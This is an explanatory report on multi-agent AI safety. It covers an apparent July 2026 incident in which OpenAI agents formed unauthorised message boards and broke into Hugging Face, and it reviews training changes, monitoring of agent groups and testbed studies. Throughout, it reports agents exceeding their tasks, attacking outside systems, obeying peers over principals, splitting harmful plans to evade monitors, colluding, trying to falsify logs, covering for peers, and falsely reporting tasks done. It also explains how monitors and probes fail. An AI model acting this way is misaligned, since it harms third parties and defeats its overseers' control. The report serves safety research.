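A safety lead can help a team that someone has set up, but agents can also form groups on their own. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone joined their peers on a message board, where no principal had appointed a safety lead. OpenAI has since begun to change how it trains its models to behave in such situations.

The first change is to how agents are graded on broken tasks. If a scoring rule gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, an agent with an impossible task scores 0 by stopping, but 0.05 on average by cheating with a 5% chance of success. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that also assess how an agent went about a task, and that reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

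The reward for stopping has to be set carefully. If stopping always earned 0.5, an agent with a 40% chance of solving a task honestly would do better to give up. The grader therefore has to identify which tasks are broken, and even OpenAI was unsure about some of the ExploitGym tasks.

The second change is to build training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original task when they come across exposed credentials or "persuasive peers". OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for intervening during training, based on the severity of the misbehaviour.

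The best evidence that the models have improved comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack:

| Behaviour in tests without the usual safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted shortcut during a very hard ExploitGym task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Considered contacting other agents during such a task | 43% | under 4% |
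| Engaged with a planted message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's unauthorised instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |

These improvements are large, but they do not show which part of the training produced them. OpenAI released Astra eight days after it announced the changes, and had said that many of them were already going into its next models. Astra also differs from Sol in other ways, including the data used before reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of the new graders and environments, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with them and one without.

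The biggest improvements came in tests that resembled the July incident. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to imitate the planted shortcut, and that it wrote the test of warnings after Astra's training had finished. Astra had therefore not simply learned the answers. Improvements elsewhere were smaller. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks based on OpenAI staff's own work, serious violations fell from 73 to 34. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

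Astra may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41–51% of its chain-of-thought samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were little evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

None of the message tests put a large group of Astra agents together. During the ExploitGym tasks, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. At that rate, two or three agents in a group of 1,200 would try, and in May a single agent's note was enough to start a message board. The other agents would still have to respond, and Astra responds less readily than Sol. OpenAI has also noticed the same user's agents contacting one another inside Codex, and none of these tests measures how often.

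### Less safe, or better at the job?

The consultancy teams may have scored higher on business and lower on ethics partly because they were better at carrying out a harmful request. Dividing the work let them explore more solutions, and in both the loan task and the sepsis task some teams found solutions with high ethics scores and reasonable business scores. But ability doesn't fully explain the difference, because the single agent with the loan task declined to write a profitable proposal rather than trying and failing.

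The sepsis results are harder to explain by greater capability. With Mythos Preview, adding the safety lead and document raised the share of cases caught by 84 percentage points, so the ordinary teams caught at most 16% on average. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for treating 14 of the 100 patients, and choosing those 14 at random would catch about 14% of cases. The teams' programs therefore did little or no better than chance. A single agent caught 59 percentage points more than the ordinary teams, which suggests that the teams failed to test their work rather than found a clever way to save money.

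Paliskara and colleagues' results also count against the idea that teams are generally more capable. Their groups were often worse at the job itself.

### Other models, and roles under pressure

It is unclear how far the safety results extend beyond Claude. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Shen and colleagues found similar gaps between teams and single agents with Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, but not with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. This is weak evidence that GPT teams are safer, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. When they scored the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules instead of Claude's constitution, they found gaps in only some tasks, including the loan task.

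Newer Claude models haven't steadily closed the gap either. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' tests shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to about 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed the same in the news task. The large sepsis gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues measured came from models released after Opus 4.5. The two studies organised their teams differently, so the results don't show that the models got worse, but they do show that a good result with one model and team doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

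Srinivasan and colleagues tested the team roles under some pressure by repeating the consultancy tasks with instructions that put business first. They gave the team an ethics lead with authority over the other agents and a place outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised the scores further. This is encouraging because ordinary agents that raised concerns in the earlier consultancy were cut out of the conversation.

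A prompt that stresses profit applies only mild pressure. The researchers did not have a manager overrule the lead, let the lead run out of time, or add an agent that was trying to deceive it. The lead also ran on the same model as the other agents, so it would probably miss the same problems they tend to miss. It knew what to look for because the task stated the safety goal. In a real project, the worst danger may be one that nobody has written down, which is a problem for any simulation.

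The team remedies could also conflict with the new training. An agent trained to keep strictly to its own task may be even less likely to fix another agent's dangerous code, and one trained to distrust its peers may ignore a safety lead's warning. Naming a lead avoids the first problem because checking the whole system becomes that agent's task. To avoid the second, the other agents need a way to verify that the principal gave the lead its authority. Otherwise, any agent could call itself the safety lead. In July, one agent took another's "GO" as permission to continue an attack.

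## What can a monitor see of a group of agents?

A monitor that checks agents one at a time can see what each agent does, and often why, but not the combined effect of their actions. It needs records from all the agents to see that, and a way to tell which records are related. Even then, it may raise so many false alarms that staff overlook the real ones.

"Global monitoring" can mean two things. System-wide monitoring covers all the agents in one deployment, such as the online shop's seventeen. Cross-company monitoring covers agents that belong to different organisations, perhaps in different countries. The shop can monitor its own agents without help, but to follow a refund through its bank's agents, it needs the bank's records, which the bank may not want to share.

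| What monitoring needs | In one deployment | Across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | A number for each agent, linked to its parent and its job | Identifiers that every company can verify |
| Linked logs | One place to search all the agents' actions | Logs in matching formats, or a way to put questions to another company's logs |
| Records of messages and delegation | A copy of everything the agents send or hand on | A record of every hand-off that crosses a company boundary |
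| Authority to act | Somebody who can pause the group | A contract or law that settles who may demand records or a pause |

### Three actions that pass review

Three of the shop's agents exposed its customer records without any of them doing something obviously wrong. Suppose a separate reviewer checks each agent:

| Action | Why the reviewer approves it | What the reviewer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
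| Copy the customer table to the test server | Realistic data makes tests better | Another agent is about to open the server to the internet |
| Open the test server to the internet | The designers need to see the new pages | The server holds customer records |
| Switch off the server's logs | The disk is nearly full | The server is public and holds customer records |

More careful reviewers wouldn't help much, because the missing facts are in the other agents' records. A monitor with all three records could use a simple rule, such as raising an alert whenever a server that holds customer data is open to the internet. It would have to recognise that the three agents were referring to the same server, possibly by different names, but it wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives.

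People can also divide up a harmful plan deliberately. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a hacking group that got past Anthropic's monitoring by having Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts for other Claude agents. Anderson concludes that a group may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor. Part of the remedy may be to identify which agents are working together. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports that, in a study by Makins and colleagues, an attack split among several copies of a model got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

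### Identifiers and linked logs

The usual proposal for telling which records belong together is to give each agent an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching it to certain outputs, such as requests to a bank, so that an investigator can trace an action to an agent, its user, and the companies that developed and deployed it. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes adding a digital fingerprint of the model and its software, along with creation and expiry dates. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that identifiers could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, so that investigators who catch one can find the rest.

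The shop's log might then record that agent 12, started by agent 3 for the payment job, copied the customer table to the test server at 14:02. The shop could search the log for everything agents did for that job or to that server.

OpenAI's test systems lacked this kind of record when agents built their first message board. OpenAI had given many of its research runs the same login for the server that supplied software, so a log that listed only logins would have shown many agents as one user. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, but agents could write to the second board without logging in.

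Software can record an agent's activity automatically, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts as an advantage over human workers. The agents must not be able to change those records or stop them being kept, as one of the shop's agents did. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

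Even complete logs are expensive to understand. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, donated by OpenAI, to investigate about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 per transcript. That figure includes experiments and repeated analysis that a routine monitor would not need.

### Actions, messages, reasoning and contacts

A monitor can see what agents do, what they write to one another, what they write to themselves, or only which agents communicate with each other.

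Monitoring actions works best when a single action looks bad by itself, such as an attack on another company's computers. OpenAI has an "auto-review" system in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions. When the company later tried this system on a set of runs from the July incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Monitoring works less well for actions like copying a table to a test server, which don't look suspicious by themselves.

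*Colosseum* (2026) instead measures the actions of a group together. It uses regret, the gap between the agents' result and the best possible one, to estimate how far some of them pursued their own goal at the group's expense. If a courier's agents could deliver every parcel in 100 van-hours but took 120, the regret would be 20 hours, and the next step would be to check which agents gained from the extra driving. The method requires knowing the best possible result, which is feasible in a simulated task but not in most real jobs. It also provides evidence only after the agents have acted.

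Messages can reveal a plan earlier, if the agents discuss it where the monitor can read it. Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option, but some agents had secret instructions to get the other one chosen. In 57% of these attempts, none of those agents argued publicly for their preferred option before the vote. A monitor with access to every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of the attempts when allowed a false alarm on 1% of innocent committees. Agents may not need to exchange messages to coordinate, as when Anthropic's simulated sellers matched one another's prices through the public listings.

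A monitor that reads chains of thought can sometimes learn the reason for an action before the agent takes it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. In July, agents often wrote openly that they were going beyond their tasks. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the method misses some misbehaviour, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor reading completely honest reasoning still wouldn't have protected the shop's customer records, because none of the three agents intended to expose them.

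A monitor can find groups that nobody set up by looking at which agents contact each other. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) mentions a tool, SentinelAgent, that represents the interactions among agents as a graph. In July, a monitor could have noticed something strange in such a graph within hours, without understanding any of the messages, because none of the agents were supposed to be in contact.

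But contacts don't show what a group is doing. A team fixing a bug and a team hiding one may exchange the same number of messages. The method also misses agents that cause harm without being in touch, such as copies of one model that misread an instruction in the same way. In the shop, it would be sensible to combine a contact monitor to find unexpected groups, a few fixed rules about customer data and money, and a model that reads the linked records of any group that looks unusual.

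### Looking inside the models

A monitor can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise patterns in these numbers. In earlier tests, probes seemed to separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the probes were mostly detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluder in those tests had received and no honest agent had.

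They therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. To score a probe, they used a measure called AUROC. If you pick one colluder and one innocent agent at random, this is the chance that the probe gives the colluder the higher score, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results depended heavily on what the probe had to tell apart:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
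| Published probe, colluders against refusers | AUROC 0.46 |
| Rebuilt version of another published detector | Flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers |
| New probe trained with refusers as innocent examples | AUROC 1.00 |
| The same probe with the instruction removed from the agents' text | AUROC 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude, instruction removed | AUROC 0.73 |

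In real use, a monitor that flags refusers would punish the agents that behaved well. The last result is more promising because the probe was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and differed only in what they decided, so their activations must contain some information about the decision. But that probe caught only 45% of attempts when it falsely flagged 1% of innocent committees.

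The researchers also trained some agents to collude without being instructed to, and probes identified them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging for finding hidden goals, though the probes may have picked up some other trace of that training. Only somebody who runs the model can read its activations, so a shop that rents its models from a developer would have to rely on the developer to do it.

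### The runs that nobody monitored

Before July, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but the monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally. OpenAI says only that the monitors did not run, which could also mean that nobody had extended them to these tests. The difference matters for prevention, because a rule against switching monitors off would not help if the tests never had monitors.

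OpenAI later tested what its current monitoring system would have done and found that it would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would therefore have come on 10 July at the latest, up to two days after agents rebuilt their message board.

But by then OpenAI had used the findings of its investigation to make the monitor in its retrospective reviews better at recognising these kinds of behaviour, and it does not say how much of that improvement went into the system it tested. The result is good evidence that the attack left clear signs in the agents' reasoning, but weaker evidence that the monitors available in early July would have flagged it or that the current ones would recognise a group that behaved differently. OpenAI's summary also gives no false-alarm rate for the test.

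OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the more capable Astra class, it also requires this for all other work with tools. It eventually aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

These rules would have covered the July tests, but they depend on an accurate list of workloads, and OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model until 29 July. A company could check its coverage by comparing two independent lists, one of runs that used computing power and one of runs that sent records to the monitor. Any run only on the first list would need an explanation.

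### Nine real alarms among a thousand

Good coverage makes another problem worse. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that being able to spot misbehaviour in one run is not the same as being able to raise useful alerts across millions. Suppose a company monitors a million runs, ten of which are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

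| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, one person would need more than six working weeks to get through all of them. After the first few hundred false alarms, that person may start dismissing alerts too quickly.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, staff would get about 100 false alarms and six real ones. They could handle that number much more easily, but the monitor would miss four harmful runs. AISI repeatedly adjusted one of its monitors for cheating to reduce false alarms, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

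Linked logs can improve this trade-off when agents misbehave together. Suppose the million runs come from 10,000 groups of 100, one group contains all ten harmful runs, and staff investigate a group only after at least three alerts. If the monitor's errors are independent, about 0.015% of innocent groups would reach three alerts, so staff would investigate one or two innocent groups instead of 1,000 innocent runs. They would almost certainly investigate the harmful group too, because it would stay below three alerts only if the monitor missed at least eight of the ten harmful runs.

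In practice, errors are not independent. A hundred copies of one model doing similar work may all set off the same false alarm, so harmless groups would reach three alerts more often. If the ten harmful runs were in ten different groups, this rule would miss nearly all of them. The company would still need to respond immediately to a single alert about something severe, such as an agent gaining administrator access.

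At the height of the July attack, most alerts would have been real, so false alarms would not have been the main difficulty. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, and 700 of them took part, the same monitor would have raised about 630 real alerts and 19 false ones. False alarms would have been a much bigger difficulty in May, when a single agent left a note asking for a missing file. It was easiest to intervene then, but a monitor sensitive enough to flag such a note would probably flag many harmless ones.

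### AI models as monitors

No company could employ enough people to read the records of a million runs, so AI models do most of the reading. These models may judge their own actions too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions, such as changes to a program. The models rated the actions either in a fresh conversation or right after producing them.

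Models judged an action more leniently right after producing it, especially when the action was bad. In one test, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. In another, the AUROC for telling working code from faulty code fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

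Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come mostly from judging an action within the conversation that produced it. A developer can avoid much of this bias by having the monitor judge the action in a new conversation. The developer also has to test the monitor on the model's own new actions, because the bias was weaker or absent with stored examples from other models or people.

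A fresh copy of the same model would still tend to miss what the agents miss. It might also cover for them, as models did for their peers in the peer-preservation experiments. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. For a leading developer, that could mean sending its most sensitive records to a competitor. The developer could instead run a model with freely available weights on its own computers, but that model may be less capable than the agents it watches.

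Training can make agents harder to monitor if developers reward them for avoiding the monitor's alerts. Anderson warns that if a harmful behaviour still earns a high score, agents may learn to do it less visibly or collude to hide it from the monitor. Keeping some monitors out of training would at least give developers an independent check.

### Watching across companies

For about a day in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack without knowing it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and they alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already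 replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the address of OpenAI's software server and the same outside storage account.

The companies made the connection with a few credentials, an address and an account name, and did not need to read each other's full logs. Companies could routinely exchange short lists of such details, along with the identifiers of agents they had caught misbehaving. This would help when one company already suspected something, but it wouldn't reveal a plan whose parts looked harmless to every company involved, because no company would have listed them.

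To find such a plan, somebody would have to combine much fuller records, which raises privacy problems. The shop's logs contain customers' names and addresses, what they bought, and what employees asked their agents to do. A lasting identifier could also let anyone who collected enough logs follow a person's agent from one shop to another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers could be stolen or could help attackers target particular agents and their users. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes showing identifiers only to certain parties and giving governments summary statistics. The shop could also use a different identifier with each partner and keep the key that links them, handing it over only for an investigation. Separate identifiers protect customers better, but they slow down the search for a group whose agents are spread across several companies.

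Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their logs private. Wijk and colleagues quoted more than 100 passages from agents' chains of thought in their private report to OpenAI. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word, so they had to paraphrase others. It also removed some figures, including details of transcript length. OpenAI had invited these investigators and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, so a competitor could expect far less.

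One way around this is for independent evaluators to work inside a developer, where the logs are, and test its claims about its monitors, as monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*. These include claims that the monitors cover all internal uses of the developer's agents, would detect agents operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators could tell outsiders whether each company monitors its own agents properly, but they wouldn't connect one company's records with another's unless the companies let them share their findings with each other.

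Someone would also need the authority to demand records and act on them, and it is unclear who that would be. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Küsters thinks the July incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Outsiders may therefore learn of an incident late. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered this only months later.

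## What can multi-agent testbeds show before deployment?

A multi-agent testbed can show how a group of agents fails, and whether a particular change helps, before the group deals with real customers. It can't show that the group is safe, because a test with a few dozen agents over a few hours may miss failures that are rare or slow to develop.

### The parts of a testbed

A testbed is a controlled environment in which several agents interact while researchers measure what they do together. For the online shop, it could be a copy of the payment system with invented customers and all seventeen agents running. The researchers would decide which agents can message each other and what the agents are told to do or scored on. They would then intervene, for example by sending a stop order, and measure an outcome for the whole group, such as how many customers paid twice.

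A test also needs a control condition that differs only in the intervention, so that any change in the results can be attributed to it. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents divided eight jobs between two services. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when each agent received a different number, 6.00 when agents received no number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Comparing the three conditions shows that the numbers helped because they differed, not because the prompt contained a number. Counting how often agents chose each service would not have revealed the effect, because the overall split hardly changed.

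*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents software that divides an experiment into six parts: the agents and their connections, the task, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act, and the scoring. Researchers can change one part without changing the others. They can also pair each attack condition with one that has no attack, to see whether a defence interferes with ordinary work.

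### Three tests on the shop's agents

Suppose the shop wants to test a way of stopping its agents, a rule for delegation and a monitor:

| Test | Version to try | Control condition | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | A central service withdraws every agent's permissions | The orchestrator passes the order down | Changes to the payment system more than 30 seconds after the order |
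| Delegation rule | Each hand-off uses a form with a field for limits | Agents write hand-offs as they like | Refunds over $200 without the finance manager's approval |
| Monitor | One monitor reads the linked logs of all seventeen agents | Seventeen monitors read one agent's log each | Runs in which customer records reach the internet before any alert |

Each test needs a second measure to catch remedies that work by blocking everything. The delegation test should also count valid refunds, because a form so strict that no agent issued a refund would otherwise get a perfect score. The stop-order test should count half-finished payments. The monitor test should add harmless runs, in which an agent opens a server that holds no customer data, and count the false alarms.

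The test of the stop order also needs a comparison in which the agents receive an unimportant message instead. Some agents would have finished within 30 seconds anyway, and without the comparison the shop might conclude that the order stopped them.

Groups can develop very differently from one run to the next, which makes comparisons noisy. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reduces this problem by saving a group's history at a chosen moment and continuing it several times, changing one thing each time. In the experiment, pairs of agents checked each other's work. A rule told them to accept work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were too long to send, and the reward favoured accepting. Cahyono saved a pair's history once the two agents had broken the rule together twice. The experiment produced 45 histories from three models and 1,325 continuations.

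When Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped, pairs still broke the rule together in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When he replaced one agent with a fresh copy, the new agent followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of its decisions. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every history, as did making it possible to send complete logs. With complete logs possible, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

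The shop could use the same method to test its stop order. It would let the group work for an hour, save everything, and continue from that saved point once with each version of the order. It could also test restarts, since Cahyono's results suggest that replacing one misbehaving agent may leave the habit in the other agents' memories.

### Anthropic's experiments

The experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 cover cooperation, conflict, markets and misplaced trust. In one test of cooperation, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and the same instructions, which included reviewing one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid.

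With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents 3.2, but the comparison isn't fair because roughly half of the group's findings were in code outside the independent agents' assigned parts. Within those parts, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so it makes sense to use both methods. To isolate the value of coordination, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same token budget as the group and let them search anywhere.

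Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents. In a harder test, groups of different sizes, with up to 80 agents, had twelve hours to build a fantasy game. Anthropic tried letting the agents organise themselves, giving them set roles, and putting one in charge as CEO. The choice of structure made little difference, and all the games were bad. But the models differed in how they worked together. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, but few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files. If Anthropic had measured only accepted changes, it could have concluded that agents were coordinating when they were mostly working separately.

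In the test where three agents rewrote the same program in different languages, each agent had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth that all of them could change. The agents had four hours. Anthropic sorted the 120 runs for each model by whether they ended by force, by all but one agent giving up, by truce, or not at all. Sorting runs this way can make a model look better than it behaved, since some truces came after one agent had already shut the others out.

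A truce can also be bad for the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which language ran fastest. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest. One agent had privately looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. Whether the agents stopped and asked their users, as some did, would be a better measure than whether they reached a truce.

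Two further experiments tested how agents respond to unreliable or incomplete information from peers. In the first, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a set rate, but the reports overlapped enough to expose it. As the researchers raised that rate, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

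In the second, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the task was not too hard.

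Having both tests is useful because a developer could improve either result by making the other worse. A more suspicious agent is harder to fool, but it is also more likely to dismiss the only colleague with the right information.

In the market experiment, the sellers that matched prices without a private channel could still see a public list of prices. Hiding the list in some runs would show whether they needed it to match prices. Agents that behave alike can also do damage without any agreement between them. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs, and each flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

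All the agents in these experiments were Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, with different histories and different developers.

### Games, markets and live trials

Games are cheaper to run and easier to score. Melting Pot is a collection of games originally used for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts two of them for language models. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In the other, apples grow back only if the players leave some on the trees. The hidden rules change between episodes, so a model can't simply remember a solution.

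Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models in teams of five copies, with five rounds per episode. With nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned the river as the rounds went on, and every team stripped the orchard before a round ended. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. When a single Opus 5.5 agent played with four other models, it kept cleaning the river while the others profited. In the orchard, it stopped leaving apples to regrow because the others ate them. Each team played only three episodes of each game, so small differences between models mean little.

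Concordia, from Google DeepMind, uses text instead of a map. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams designed agents to haggle, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages. The organisers scored the agents in unfamiliar scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several contestants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. All the agents ran on one small model, Gemma 2, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. But the reported drop from practice to contest is a good reason to keep some scenarios secret.

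Simulated markets have the advantage that economists know what a competitive outcome looks like. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) uses auctions in which both buyers and sellers name prices, and compares the results with economic theory and human traders. Behaviour differed between model families and between market roles. Even with a known benchmark, an experiment may lack a usable control. Cahyono also tried two market settings but had to abandon them because fresh agents did not start from competitive prices, so he couldn't tell whether a high price was a lasting effect of collusion or what the agents would have done anyway.

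Few studies observe AI agents trading with each other in live markets, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). One small exception is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the trades from one run, a total of 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. Participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, so a survey of users would not have revealed the difference.

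Live trials with real tools are better at finding problems nobody thought to test for. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to cause trouble for six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, passed unsafe practices to each other, and sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. One switched off its email program because it had no tool for deleting a confidential message. Such a trial can show that a failure is possible, but without a control condition it can't show how common the failure is or what would prevent it. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the trial is weaker evidence of how agents behave when left to themselves.

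### Resisting bad messages without refusing good ones

An early testbed showed why safety and usefulness should be measured together. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a harmful instruction that could spread to the rest and end in an explosion. They tried warnings in the agents' prompts and false memories of having safely handled an unrelated harmful request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a certain address. Separately, they measured how often agents followed instructions that were odd but harmless. The table shows averages over five models:

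| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Warning to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Warning to refuse and to stop the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings made agents safer but much less cooperative, while the false memories did not cause a similar drop in cooperation. The models were GPT-3.5 and versions of GPT-4, and whether agents follow odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well they work as a team.

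Hagag and colleagues have since measured how defences affect the number of programming tasks that agents complete. A monitor that checked every action cut the success rate of attacks through one compromised agent from 72% to 12%. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as they did without it. A different defence, in which a second model summarised whatever the agents read, reduced the share of completed tasks by 9.2 percentage points.

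So the trade-off depends on both the defence and the threat. When two agents colluded, they succeeded in 30% of runs with or without the monitor, because each action could look harmless by itself. The attacks came from fixed templates, and a person who adapted to the defences would probably have succeeded more often.

### From a test to a real group

A failure that almost never occurs in a small group of agents may be likely in a large one. If one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board, the chance that at least one does so is about 1.7% in a group of seventeen and about 70% in a group of 1,200. A developer could test many agents separately to estimate how often one starts a board, then plant a board in a small group to see which agents join. These tests would still not show what happens when hundreds of agents respond to one another. Testing groups of several sizes helps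 to show a trend. In Anthropic's game-building test, the share of accepted changes fell as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply with the older models, but applying that trend to a group of 1,200 would mean extrapolating by a factor of fifteen.

The mix of models also matters, as the change in Opus 5.5's behaviour in the orchard shows. The shop should test copies of one model if that is what it plans to use, and add different models to stand in for the bank's and the courier's agents.

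A model may also behave better because it suspects a test, which Apollo Research found possible with GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test in its chain of thought with runs in which it doesn't, although a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. *Project Deal* suggests another approach, since only one of its four markets led to real trades. A company could run several copies of a job and use the result of one, without telling the agents which one it will use.

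Each test also has to be run many times. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) notes that the same test can turn out differently each time, even for one agent. By default, Paliskara and colleagues ran each of their scenarios 20 times per arrangement. That is enough to detect a large difference, such as a stop order that works in 44% of runs against one that works in 95%, but far too few to detect rare failures. If a group behaves well in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The shop would need about 300 runs without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%. Those runs would take about 8 billion tokens if each used 27 million, as Anthropic's group of 45 did.

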